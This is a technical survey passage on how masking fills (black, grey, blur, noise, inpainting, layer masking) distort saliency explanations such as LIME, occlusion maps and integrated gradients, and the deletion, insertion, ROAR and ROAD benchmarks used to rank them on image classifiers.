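An unstable ranking may still identify regions that matter. Jain and colleagues checked this with the top-$k$ ablation test, which masks the $k$ highest-ranked regions and records whether the prediction changes. With a good ranking, the prediction should change after fewer regions are masked than with a poor one. They tested each network with four rankings: LIME explanations from the network itself, from an identical network trained from a different random start, and from the other architecture, plus a random order.

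On the ResNet-50, all four orders changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by its twin's explanation. The ResNet-50's explanation and the random order changed few.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the networks they had retrained on half-masked images. The ResNet-50's own explanation now did better than the other three, while the results for ViT-S hardly changed. Sampling noise alone can't explain the ordinary ResNet-50's failure, since the same LIME procedure produced useful rankings for the retrained version. But the retrained network probably reacts less erratically to masks, which would make $\sigma$ smaller, so the masks may cause some of what looks like sampling noise in the ordinary network.

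When superpixels were used instead of patches, the rankings were again harder to distinguish on the ResNet-50 than on ViT-S. Masking random superpixels affected ViT-S more than masking random patches, probably because the superpixels were larger on average.

Because the test itself masks the image, the ResNet-50's result has two possible causes. Its LIME explanation may be no better than a random order, or the black patches may disrupt the network so much that even a good ranking shows no advantage. Jain and colleagues favour the second possibility. The arrangement of the patches may also contribute. Important patches tend to lie next to each other, and connected black areas disrupt a ResNet-50 less than scattered squares do. A random order removes less of the important content, but its scattered squares may disrupt the network enough to compensate.

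### LIME with layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi come closer to separating the two explanations. They changed only the masks inside LIME and always used grey for the ablation test. They computed explanations for 512 images, using 500 masked versions of each. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with 16 by 16 patches.

| Masks inside LIME | Accuracy after removing the top 20 patches | Alignment with the object | Jaccard similarity of the top 20 patches and the object |
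|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.701 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Grey | 0.609 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.186 |

In the first column, lower is better. When LIME uses layer masking, removing the 20 patches it ranks highest reduces accuracy to 0.334, less than half the accuracy left when it uses black masks. The network, images and ablation fill are the same in both cases, so black masks evidently produce a worse ranking. Layer masking also does best with superpixels, where accuracy after ablation is 0.229 with Quickshift and 0.406 with SLIC, compared with 0.570 and 0.740 for black masks.

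Using grey patches in the ablation test probably doesn't favour layer masking. If layer masking's top patches are more concentrated on the object, they form more connected areas, and masking those should do less damage. The comparison between grey and black LIME is less reliable because the grey version uses the same fill in the explanation and the test.

Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the experiment on other networks with 200 images each. The table again refers to 16 by 16 patches.

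| Network | Accuracy after ablation: black | Grey | Layer masking | Alignment: black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.506 | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.200 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.552 | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.194 |
| DenseNet | 0.745 | 0.589 | 0.359 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.261 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.736 | 0.642 | 0.392 | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.252 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.656 | 0.072 | 0.167 | 0.203 |
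| EfficientNet | 0.901 | 0.646 | 0.688 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.231 |

The results for EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 best answer the objection that the ablation test itself uses masking. Both networks tolerate grey patches well because their training images contained grey areas, so the ablation does little damage beyond removing content. When LIME uses black masks, removing the 20 patches it ranks highest leaves accuracy at about 90%, compared with 66% to 69% when it uses layer masking. The black masks must therefore have distorted the ranking itself.

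In the ablation test, LIME scores better with grey masking than with layer masking on these two networks, although the gap for EfficientNet is small for a sample of 200 images. Grey also scores slightly better than layer masking on DenseNet when the regions are superpixels. Black scores worst in every row.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested how well each kind of mask suits a linear model. They showed the network one patch at a time, summed the resulting features and compared the sum with the features of the whole image. For a ResNet-50 and 16 by 16 patches, the cosine similarity was 0.385 with black, 0.437 with grey and 0.649 with layer masking. Layer masking's higher score fits its better explanations. However, ViT-B/16 scored only about 0.09 with black, grey or dropped tokens, although token dropping gives useful LIME rankings in the smaller ViT-S. The test leaves one patch visible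 at a time, while LIME shows about half of them, so the test may be a poor guide to how LIME performs.

### Object outlines as a yardstick

The alignment score compares LIME's weights with an object outline drawn by people. For each patch $i$, Balasubramanian and Feizi add up the outline's values minus their average over the whole image. This gives a number $g_i$ that is positive for patches mostly on the object and negative for patches mostly off it. The score is the cosine similarity between these numbers and the LIME weights:

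$$\frac{\sum_i g_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

Random weights score zero on average, and weights proportional to $g_i$ score 1.

This score can fall even when the ranking stays the same. The $g_i$ sum to zero, so adding a constant to every weight leaves the numerator unchanged but usually increases the denominator. In the three-region example, if the object fills region A, adding 3 to each of the weights 3, 2 and 1 lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.14. A uniform penalty per masked patch could therefore explain part of the low score for black masks.

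The Jaccard similarity with the object avoids this problem because it depends only on which patches are in the top 20. Its weakness is that even a random ranking scores above zero. Twenty patches cover about 10% of the picture, so if an object covers 35% of it, a random choice scores about 0.086 and a perfect one 0.29. Black LIME's measured score of 0.087 is about what chance would produce if the objects were about that large.

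A low score would still not prove the explanation wrong, because a classifier may rely on something outside the object. Fong and Vedaldi found that a network's "chocolate sauce" score depended more on a spoon than on the jar of sauce. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. A map that highlighted the spoon would correctly show what the network relied on but score badly against an outline of the jar.

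Sturmfels and colleagues built a more extreme case in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They altered pictures of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct digit. A network trained on these pictures was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, traced the digits and looked more convincing than a map that correctly highlighted the corner.

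LIME highlighted the foreground more in ViT-S and the retrained ResNet-50, but Jain and colleagues likewise caution that an explanation that matches human intuition is not necessarily a good one. The outlines are most useful when they agree with the ablation test, as they do when black masks are compared with layer masking.

### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for a small mask that lowers the class score, instead of trying random ones. Jain and colleagues adapted it to a 14 by 14 grid $m$ with one value per patch, where 1 keeps the patch and 0 makes it black. The search minimises

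$$0.01\,\|1-m\|_1 + 0.2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + f_c(x_m).$$

The first term discourages masking more than necessary. The second favours smooth masks, where TV measures differences between neighbouring patches. The third is the score of class $c$ for the masked picture $x_m$. The method also adds a little noise to the picture.

In the top-$k$ ablation test on the ordinary ResNet-50, the rankings from this method and from LIME were both indistinguishable from random ones. In both cases, this may be due to the test as well as the explanation. Jain and colleagues could not apply the method to ViT-S with token dropping, because the search needs values between 0 and 1 and a token can't be partly dropped.

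Fong and Vedaldi's own evidence is more favourable, but they learned their masks with blur. They blurred the masks further, turned them into simple cut-outs and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The class probability of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, fell quickly whether they filled the cut-outs with blur, a constant colour or noise. The masks therefore did not depend on a single fill. But they did not test random cut-outs for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the fill.

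Blurring can also distort importance estimates, because a classifier may still recognize a fully blurred picture. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, completely blurred 2,000 pictures, and a ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. For some of these pictures, no blur mask can remove the class, so the search for a mask may cover the whole image without identifying any particular region.

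### Occlusion maps and Shapley values

Occlusion maps, which Zeiler and Fergus popularised, mask only one patch at a time. In the three-region example, this gives drops of 3, 2 and 1 even with the penalty for neighbouring pairs, since no two regions are masked together. A single 29 by 29 patch, the size Agarwal and Nguyen use, also has a border of only 116 pixels, compared with about 2,900 for a random half of the 16 by 16 patches. Occlusion maps should therefore be less affected by missingness bias than LIME, but no published measurement seems to compare the two directly.

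Agarwal and Nguyen illustrate the difference with a picture of a freight car. A ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 on the original picture. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when one of LIME's random masks greyed out much of the background but left the car visible. If these drops measured importance, the background would matter more than the car. Lost context alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop with the car in view, although the tracks and surroundings may be real evidence for a freight car, and this is a single selected picture.

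The choice of fill also affects the estimated importance of a whole object. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the birds in 1,000 pictures with different fills and tested an Inception-v3 that had classified 92.3% of the intact pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with an inpainter (a generative model that paints plausible content) and 4.4% with noise. The bird's estimated importance, measured by the drop in accuracy, therefore ranged from 66 to 88 percentage points.

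They then used the inpainter in occlusion maps, LIME and a modified form of learned masks. The resulting explanations were about as accurate as the originals or more so, and they were less sensitive to the methods' settings. But the inpainter works poorly when large areas are missing. Given only a bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. LIME may have the same problem because it masks about half of the regions.

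Shapley values do not avoid the problem of masked neighbours. In the three-region example, the exact values under the penalty for neighbouring pairs are again 4.5, 5 and 2.5. More sampling would not correct the ranking, because the error lies in the classifier's outputs. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but weights the masks differently. According to Tan and colleagues, a mask that leaves $k$ of $d$ regions visible has the weight

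$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

The $\binom{d}{k}$ masks that leave $k$ of the $d$ regions visible have a combined weight of $(d-1)/(k(d-k))$, which is largest when nearly all regions are visible or nearly all are masked. For 196 patches, about 31% of the total weight falls on masks that leave less than a tenth of the picture visible. An ordinary ResNet-50 is already close to chance when half of its patches are black, so much of the regression would depend on outputs that contain almost no information about the picture.

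The later LIME and SHAP results from Sridhar and colleagues concern output corrections, not the agreement between fills. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that, because masked inputs differ from real ones, a developer can deliberately build a model that hides its use of race or gender from LIME and SHAP.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients depends on a replacement value without masking separate regions. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often completely black, and gradually turns it into the real image $x$. The importance of pixel value $i$ is

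$$\phi_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral averages how sensitive the output $f$ is to that value along the path from the baseline to the photograph, and the factor in front is the total change in the value. With a black baseline, the images on this path are dimmed versions of the photograph, so they contain no scattered squares.

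The factor in front causes a different distortion. A black pixel does not change on the way from a black baseline, so its importance is zero however the network uses it. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with an Inception V4 network and a picture of a killer whale, whose black parts receive no importance. The scores of all pixels must add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the scores for the rest of the picture account for the whole difference. A baseline of another colour gives zero importance to pixels of that colour instead.

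The dimmed images may also cause errors. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, the network's output rises steeply while the picture is still very dark and then levels off, so much of the importance comes from images darker than most photographs.

One remedy is to average over many baselines drawn from the training photographs, so that no single colour is always overlooked. This needs more computation to give a stable result. Sturmfels and colleagues compared it with several other baselines in top-$k$ ablation tests on 1,000 images. Training photographs and random noise did well whether the test replaced pixels with their average or with blur. A blurred baseline matched them when the test also used blur, so part of its success may come from using the same fill in the explanation and the test.

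## Distortion of the tests that rank saliency methods

There are many ways to compute a saliency map, so researchers need tests that show which maps describe a classifier most accurately. The most common tests mask pixels in the map's order of importance and record the classifier's output. A method can score well because its maps are accurate, or because masks that follow its maps happen to disturb the network in a way that raises the score.

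### Deletion and insertion scores

Both scores start from a ranking of an image's $d$ pixels. Let $x_{-k}$ be the image with the $k$ highest-ranked pixels masked, and $x_{+k}$ the image with everything except those $k$ pixels masked. If $f$ is the output for the class under study, the scores are

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{+k}).$$

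With a good ranking, the output should collapse soon after masking begins, giving a low deletion score, and recover after only a few pixels are restored, giving a high insertion score. The deletion score is close to a top-$k$ ablation test repeated for every $k$. The insertion score equals the area under a curve that masks the least important pixels first, because showing only the top $k$ pixels is the same as masking the other $d-k$.

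The deletion and insertion scores depend on very different images. Suppose a saliency map is so good that its top 10% of pixels carry the whole prediction. In the deletion test, the output vanishes once those pixels are masked, so the entire score comes from images with at most 10% of their pixels masked. In the insertion test, the output reaches full strength once those pixels are visible and stays there, so half of the score comes from images with at least 45% of their pixels masked.

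### Rankings under eleven replacement values

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried eleven replacement values: zero, the average and median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image itself, a random colour, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement value, so an evaluator could favour a particular method by choosing a value that suits it.

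The rankings appear as charts, without a measure of overall agreement. Some of the changes in rank may be swaps between methods with nearly equal scores.

Insertion rankings were much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's internal features for each masked image were from those of the nearest known image. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were clearly out-of-distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not. They argue that, whatever the fill, insertion rewards methods that bring the images back into distribution in the fewest steps. This makes the stable rankings suspect but does not prove them wrong, because methods that really differ in quality would also keep their order across fills.

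The insertion test starts from an image that consists entirely of the fill, which is also a problem. Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 such images, and it confidently predicted a class for most of the fills they tried. If a fill resembles one class, masking can raise the output for that class, and even an accurate map will then get a poor deletion score on pictures of that class.

The tests were repeated on a vision transformer with 6,000 explanations and nine replacement values. Deletion rankings were as unstable as on the ResNet-50, and insertion rankings were less stable. These tests did not include token dropping, so the transformer still processed the replaced pixels.

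### The same problem in a linear model

Picard and colleagues also show that the best saliency method depends on the fill in a model as simple as $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-c)$. If $u_j$ is the $j$-th pixel to be replaced, the deletion score is

$$f(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,w_{u_j}(x_{u_j}-c).$$

The drop in output from the first pixel removed counts $d$ times in the score, and the drop from the last counts only once, so the score is lowest when the pixels with the largest $w_i(x_i-c)$ are removed first. If the fill is zero, the best order is from largest to smallest $w_i x_i$. In a linear model, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion maps with a zero fill, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value all produce exactly this order.

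If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, which depends on the pixel's weight but no longer on its value. This noise is positive on average, so it raises the output at pixels with positive weights. The pixels with the lowest weights should therefore be changed first, and the plain gradient, which ranks pixels by $w_i$, gives the worst possible order. Picard and colleagues conclude that it is the best method because of a sign error in their proof. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking for added noise differs from the best ranking for setting pixels to zero.

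The best order for removing pixels can depend on whether they are replaced with black or white. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 2 to a pixel with value 0.9 and a weight of −1 to a pixel with value 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Blackening the first pixel lowers the output by 1.8, and blackening the second raises it by 0.5. Whitening the first raises the output by 0.2, and whitening the second lowers it by 0.5. The order that lowers the output fastest therefore starts with the first pixel when the replacement is black and with the second when it is white.

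A linear model has no training distribution to depart from and can't misclassify a masked image as a maze, so missingness bias plays no part in this example. Both rankings are correct, one for importance relative to black and the other for importance relative to white. Some of the instability on the ResNet-50 probably has the same harmless cause, and a more natural-looking fill would not remove it. But this doesn't explain why the insertion rankings are stable. In a linear model, the best order for deletion is also the best for insertion, so the deletion and insertion rankings should vary equally.

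Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information and keeps the image close to those the network was trained on. The existing fills they tested achieve one at the expense of the other. Inpainting doesn't solve this either, because it would replace the snow around a husky with more snow, leaving that information in the image even if the classifier relied on it.

They propose a fill designed for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes every feature entering the last layer zero, so that the logits equal the constants $b_k$. This fill gave a better compromise between the two aims. However, it is neutral only when it covers the whole image, and a partly covered photograph still contains borders between fill and content. The comparison also doesn't show whether tests using this fill rank saliency methods more correctly.

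### An upper limit on the damage from masking

A more optimistic result comes from Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*. They split the loss of accuracy under masking into one part due to missing information and another due to artefacts of the mask. Let $F$ be the accuracy lost when the most important pixels go first, added up over all masked fractions from zero to some limit, and let $U$ be the same quantity when the least important go first. Then

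$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A,$$

where $I$ stands for information and $A$ for artefacts. An experiment measures only $F$ and $U$, but it can still put a limit on $F_A$.

1. Assume that removing information never improves accuracy. Then $U_I$ is at least zero, and $U_A \le U$.
2. Mask each picture according to the saliency map of a different, randomly chosen picture, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. Call the resulting losses $F^s$ and $U^s$. The borrowed map contains no information about this picture, so both orders should remove equally useful content, and $F^s - U^s$ should come from artefacts alone.
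3. Assume that the masks cause the same artefacts on average in either picture. Then $F_A - U_A \approx F^s - U^s$.
4. Combine the two results:

$$F_A = U_A + (F_A - U_A) \;\le\; U + F^s - U^s = \delta.$$

The loss from missing information therefore lies between $F-\delta$ and $F$. If masking the least important pixels causes little loss, and the masking order makes little difference with borrowed maps, artefacts can't explain a large $F$.

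Brocki and Chung applied this to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They replaced pixels with blurred ones, using a blur strong enough to reduce accuracy on fully blurred pictures to zero. They compared a random order with four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 15 noisy copies of the picture; squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients before averaging; and integrated gradients. The table gives the results for masked fractions up to 40%, as areas multiplied by 100.

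| Ranking | Measured loss $F$ | Limit on artefacts $\delta$ | Loss from missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |
| Plain gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |

Only the ranges for the two versions of SmoothGrad overlap. Brocki and Chung conclude that artefacts are small enough to still allow a meaningful ranking.

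The limits are low mainly because of squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest $U$, so its $U$ is used in every row. That $U$ is at most 1.0. Dividing by the range of 0.4 gives an average loss of at most 2.5 percentage points when the pixels it ranks lowest are blurred, compared with about 20 points for a random order.

Both assumptions could fail. Masking can remove evidence against the correct class, which raises accuracy and hides part of the artefacts' effect. A border that cuts through the object may also do more harm than one in the sky, and a borrowed, shifted map will cut through the object less often than the picture's own map. The true share of artefacts may then exceed $\delta$. Even a small excess could reverse the order of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, since only 0.6 separates their ranges. SmoothGrad's advantage over a random order is much safer, because artefacts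 would have to account for at least 9.2 of SmoothGrad's 17.3 to cancel it, about nine times the estimated limit.

### Why LIME looked random and gradients did not

On the same type of network, Jain and colleagues could not distinguish LIME's rankings from a random order. They masked whole patches with black and ranked regions with LIME, whereas Brocki and Chung blurred single pixels and ranked them with gradients.

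Blur causes less missingness bias than fixed colours in a ResNet-50, so it should make a test more reliable. Masking pixels instead of patches should make a test less reliable, at least with a fixed colour, because smaller regions have more border for their area and do more damage. Gradient methods have an advantage over LIME before the test begins, because LIME builds its ranking from heavily masked pictures, while the plain gradient uses only the intact picture and SmoothGrad adds only noise to it.

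Later results show that blur is not essential. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023), Brocki and Chung set individual pixels to zero, which was mid-grey in their ImageNet setup. They scored each saliency method by the area between the output curves for least-important-first and most-important-first masking, so a random order scores zero on average. On an ordinary ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 15.9 and SmoothGrad 36.4.

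The remaining differences are between grey and black masks and between gradients and LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi's ablation test with grey patches clearly separated good LIME rankings from bad ones on a ResNet-50, so masking patches does not in itself make such a test useless. The most likely explanation is that black masks had already degraded LIME's ranking, and the black patches in the test then hid whatever quality was left. No published study appears to have varied these conditions one at a time.

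### Retraining for every saliency method

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the effect of unfamiliar masks by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows.

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the masked training images and measure their accuracy on the masked test images.
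4. Prefer the method whose masks reduce accuracy the most.

They compared 18 methods on three datasets and trained five ResNet-50s for each condition, about 1,350 in total. Their controls were a random order and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the classifier.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that passes only positive signals backwards) did no better than the random order. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, did far better than the random order.

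This result contradicts the blur experiment, where SmoothGrad came first and all four methods beat the random order. Brocki and Chung suspect that ROAR scores accurate maps poorly when the retrained network can find the same information in other pixels.

The leak through mask outlines that Rong and colleagues measured suggests a second cause of poor ROAR scores, at least for SmoothGrad. The masks that gave almost 80% accuracy on their own came from combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients. Retraining makes the mask familiar to the network, but it also lets the network learn these outlines. Accuracy then stays high after the most important pixels are removed, and the map wrongly gets a poor ROAR score.

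### Filling from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues therefore changed the fill in their ROAD method (remove and debias), which replaces removed pixels with the noisy average of neighbouring pixels and skips the retraining. They tested it on eight saliency methods: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and with the three kinds of averaging.

A consistent test should rank saliency methods similarly whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first, and whether or not the tester retrains the network. The table gives the rank correlations on CIFAR-10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

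| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed colour and retraining, SmoothGrad combined with integrated gradients ranked last among the four variants of integrated gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important pixels were removed first. With the neighbour fill, it ranked first in both orders. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Rong and colleagues report that experiments on Food-101, which has larger photographs, support these findings.

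Leaked outlines may cause much of the inconsistency, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings were just as inconsistent without retraining, when the network had no chance to learn what the outlines mean. Unfamiliar masks are a plausible cause in that case, and the neighbour fill reduces that problem too.

Agreement between tests does not prove that they are right, since they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. For ROAD, the likely reason is the fill. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated hidden pixel restores it almost exactly. Hiding scattered pixels therefore removes very little information, even if the network relies on them. A smooth map marks connected areas, whose interior the fill can't recover. This may also have helped SmoothGrad rank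 first.

### Training once with masked images

Brocki and Chung avoided repeated retraining by training the classifier on masked images in advance. In half of the training batches, they zeroed up to 30% of the pixels, along with some squares up to 10 pixels wide. The masks were random and independent of any saliency map, so one network could be used to test every method. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101 and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

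The preparation changed the scores considerably. The next table shows the area between the two output curves for a ResNet-50 on Food-101. A larger area is better. Unsigned maps use only the size of each saliency score, while signed maps also distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. For gradients and SmoothGrad, producing a signed map requires multiplying by the pixel value.

| Method | Ordinary network | Trained with masks |
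|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, unsigned | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad, unsigned | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Plain gradient, unsigned | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |

Gradient times input rises from last place to third. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.02. Scores jump similarly on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, signed integrated gradients rises from 15.9 to 61.8.

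The output curves suggest a reason. When the least important pixels are masked first, the first to go are those that a signed map marks as evidence against the class, so the output for that class should rise at first. It rises in the network trained with masks but falls immediately in the ordinary network, where Brocki and Chung suspect that damage from the masks hides the improvement.

Brocki and Chung based their earlier conclusion that a meaningful ranking survives on unsigned maps only, which may explain why this result seems to undermine it. Among the unsigned maps in this table, squared SmoothGrad is best and the plain gradient worst in both columns, and Brocki and Chung found the same on all three datasets. An ordinary network may therefore be good enough to identify the best and worst unsigned maps, but not to compare signed maps with unsigned ones.

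Part of the improvement may also come from a match between the method and the test. In a linear model, a pixel's gradient times its input value equals the amount the output falls when that pixel is set to zero. A network that handles zeroed pixels well may behave more like a linear model under this test, which would raise the method's score without making it better for other fills. The scores also apply only to the specially trained network, so they don't show how well a method explains a classifier that is already in use and was never trained on masked images.

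### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, look for consistency in the score instead of the network. Their symmetric relevance gain is the insertion score minus the deletion score. If masking a given fraction of an image costs the same output whichever pixels it covers, both scores fall by the same average amount $\bar a$, and the subtraction removes it:

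$$(\text{Insertion}-\bar a) - (\text{Deletion}-\bar a) = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}.$$

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) uses this score to compare explanations of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Each image is masked in ten steps, with its average colour as the fill. The stated reason for using this score is that the separate scores are inconsistent.

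Picard and colleagues replied with a larger test on a ResNet-50, covering 12 saliency methods and 10 replacement values. The combined ranking still changed with the replacement value, and they judge it as unstable as the separate rankings. They attribute the better results of Blücher and colleagues to the use of replacement values that removed relatively little information.

The subtraction is unlikely to remove the distortion completely, for two reasons. First, the damage from a mask depends on its arrangement as well as its area, and the pixels a map ranks highest are often more clustered than those it ranks lowest, so the damage is unlikely to cancel exactly. Second, in the linear model, the order given by $w_i(x_i-c)$ is best for both scores and therefore for their difference, and this order still depends on the fill colour $c$. The area that Brocki and Chung measured between their curves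 is essentially the same combined score, and using it did not prevent the reversals in the last table.

### Replacement values in 2026 papers

Recent evaluations still mostly use grey or average colours. For images with a label for every pixel, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, replace the top 20% of pixels within the target region with a mean value. The method that does best in this deletion test computes importance by masking regions and measuring the drop in the same output, so some of its success may come from its similarity to the test. The insertion test ranks the methods differently and tends to favour broader maps, so Sakib and colleagues use it only as a supplementary check.

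Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, filled masked areas with random noise that had the same mean and spread as the image. They had trained their ResNet-18 on images masked with this noise, so the masked test images resembled its training data. On 500 ImageNet images, their maps scored 16.0% in deletion, where lower is better, compared with 18.7% for occlusion maps. Their lead was smaller in insertion, where higher is better, at 57.5% compared with 57.2%.

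*What Pixels Are Enough?* fills masked pixels with grey for insertion, with the average colour for a separate masking test, and with ROAD's neighbour fill as a further check. It calls the masking test "deletion", but the test removes the least important pixels first and a higher score is better, so it is an insertion score by the definition above.

It tests ten methods on a ViT-B/16 with both the average-colour fill and the neighbour fill. The paper's own method comes first and SmoothGrad last in both tests. Integrated gradients rises from eighth place with the average colour to fourth with the neighbour fill, while LeGrad, a method designed for transformers, falls from fourth to eighth. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.6. The tests also differ in how much of the image they mask. The average-colour test covers masked fractions from 0% to 90%, while the neighbour-fill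 figures are for images with only the top 10% of pixels visible.
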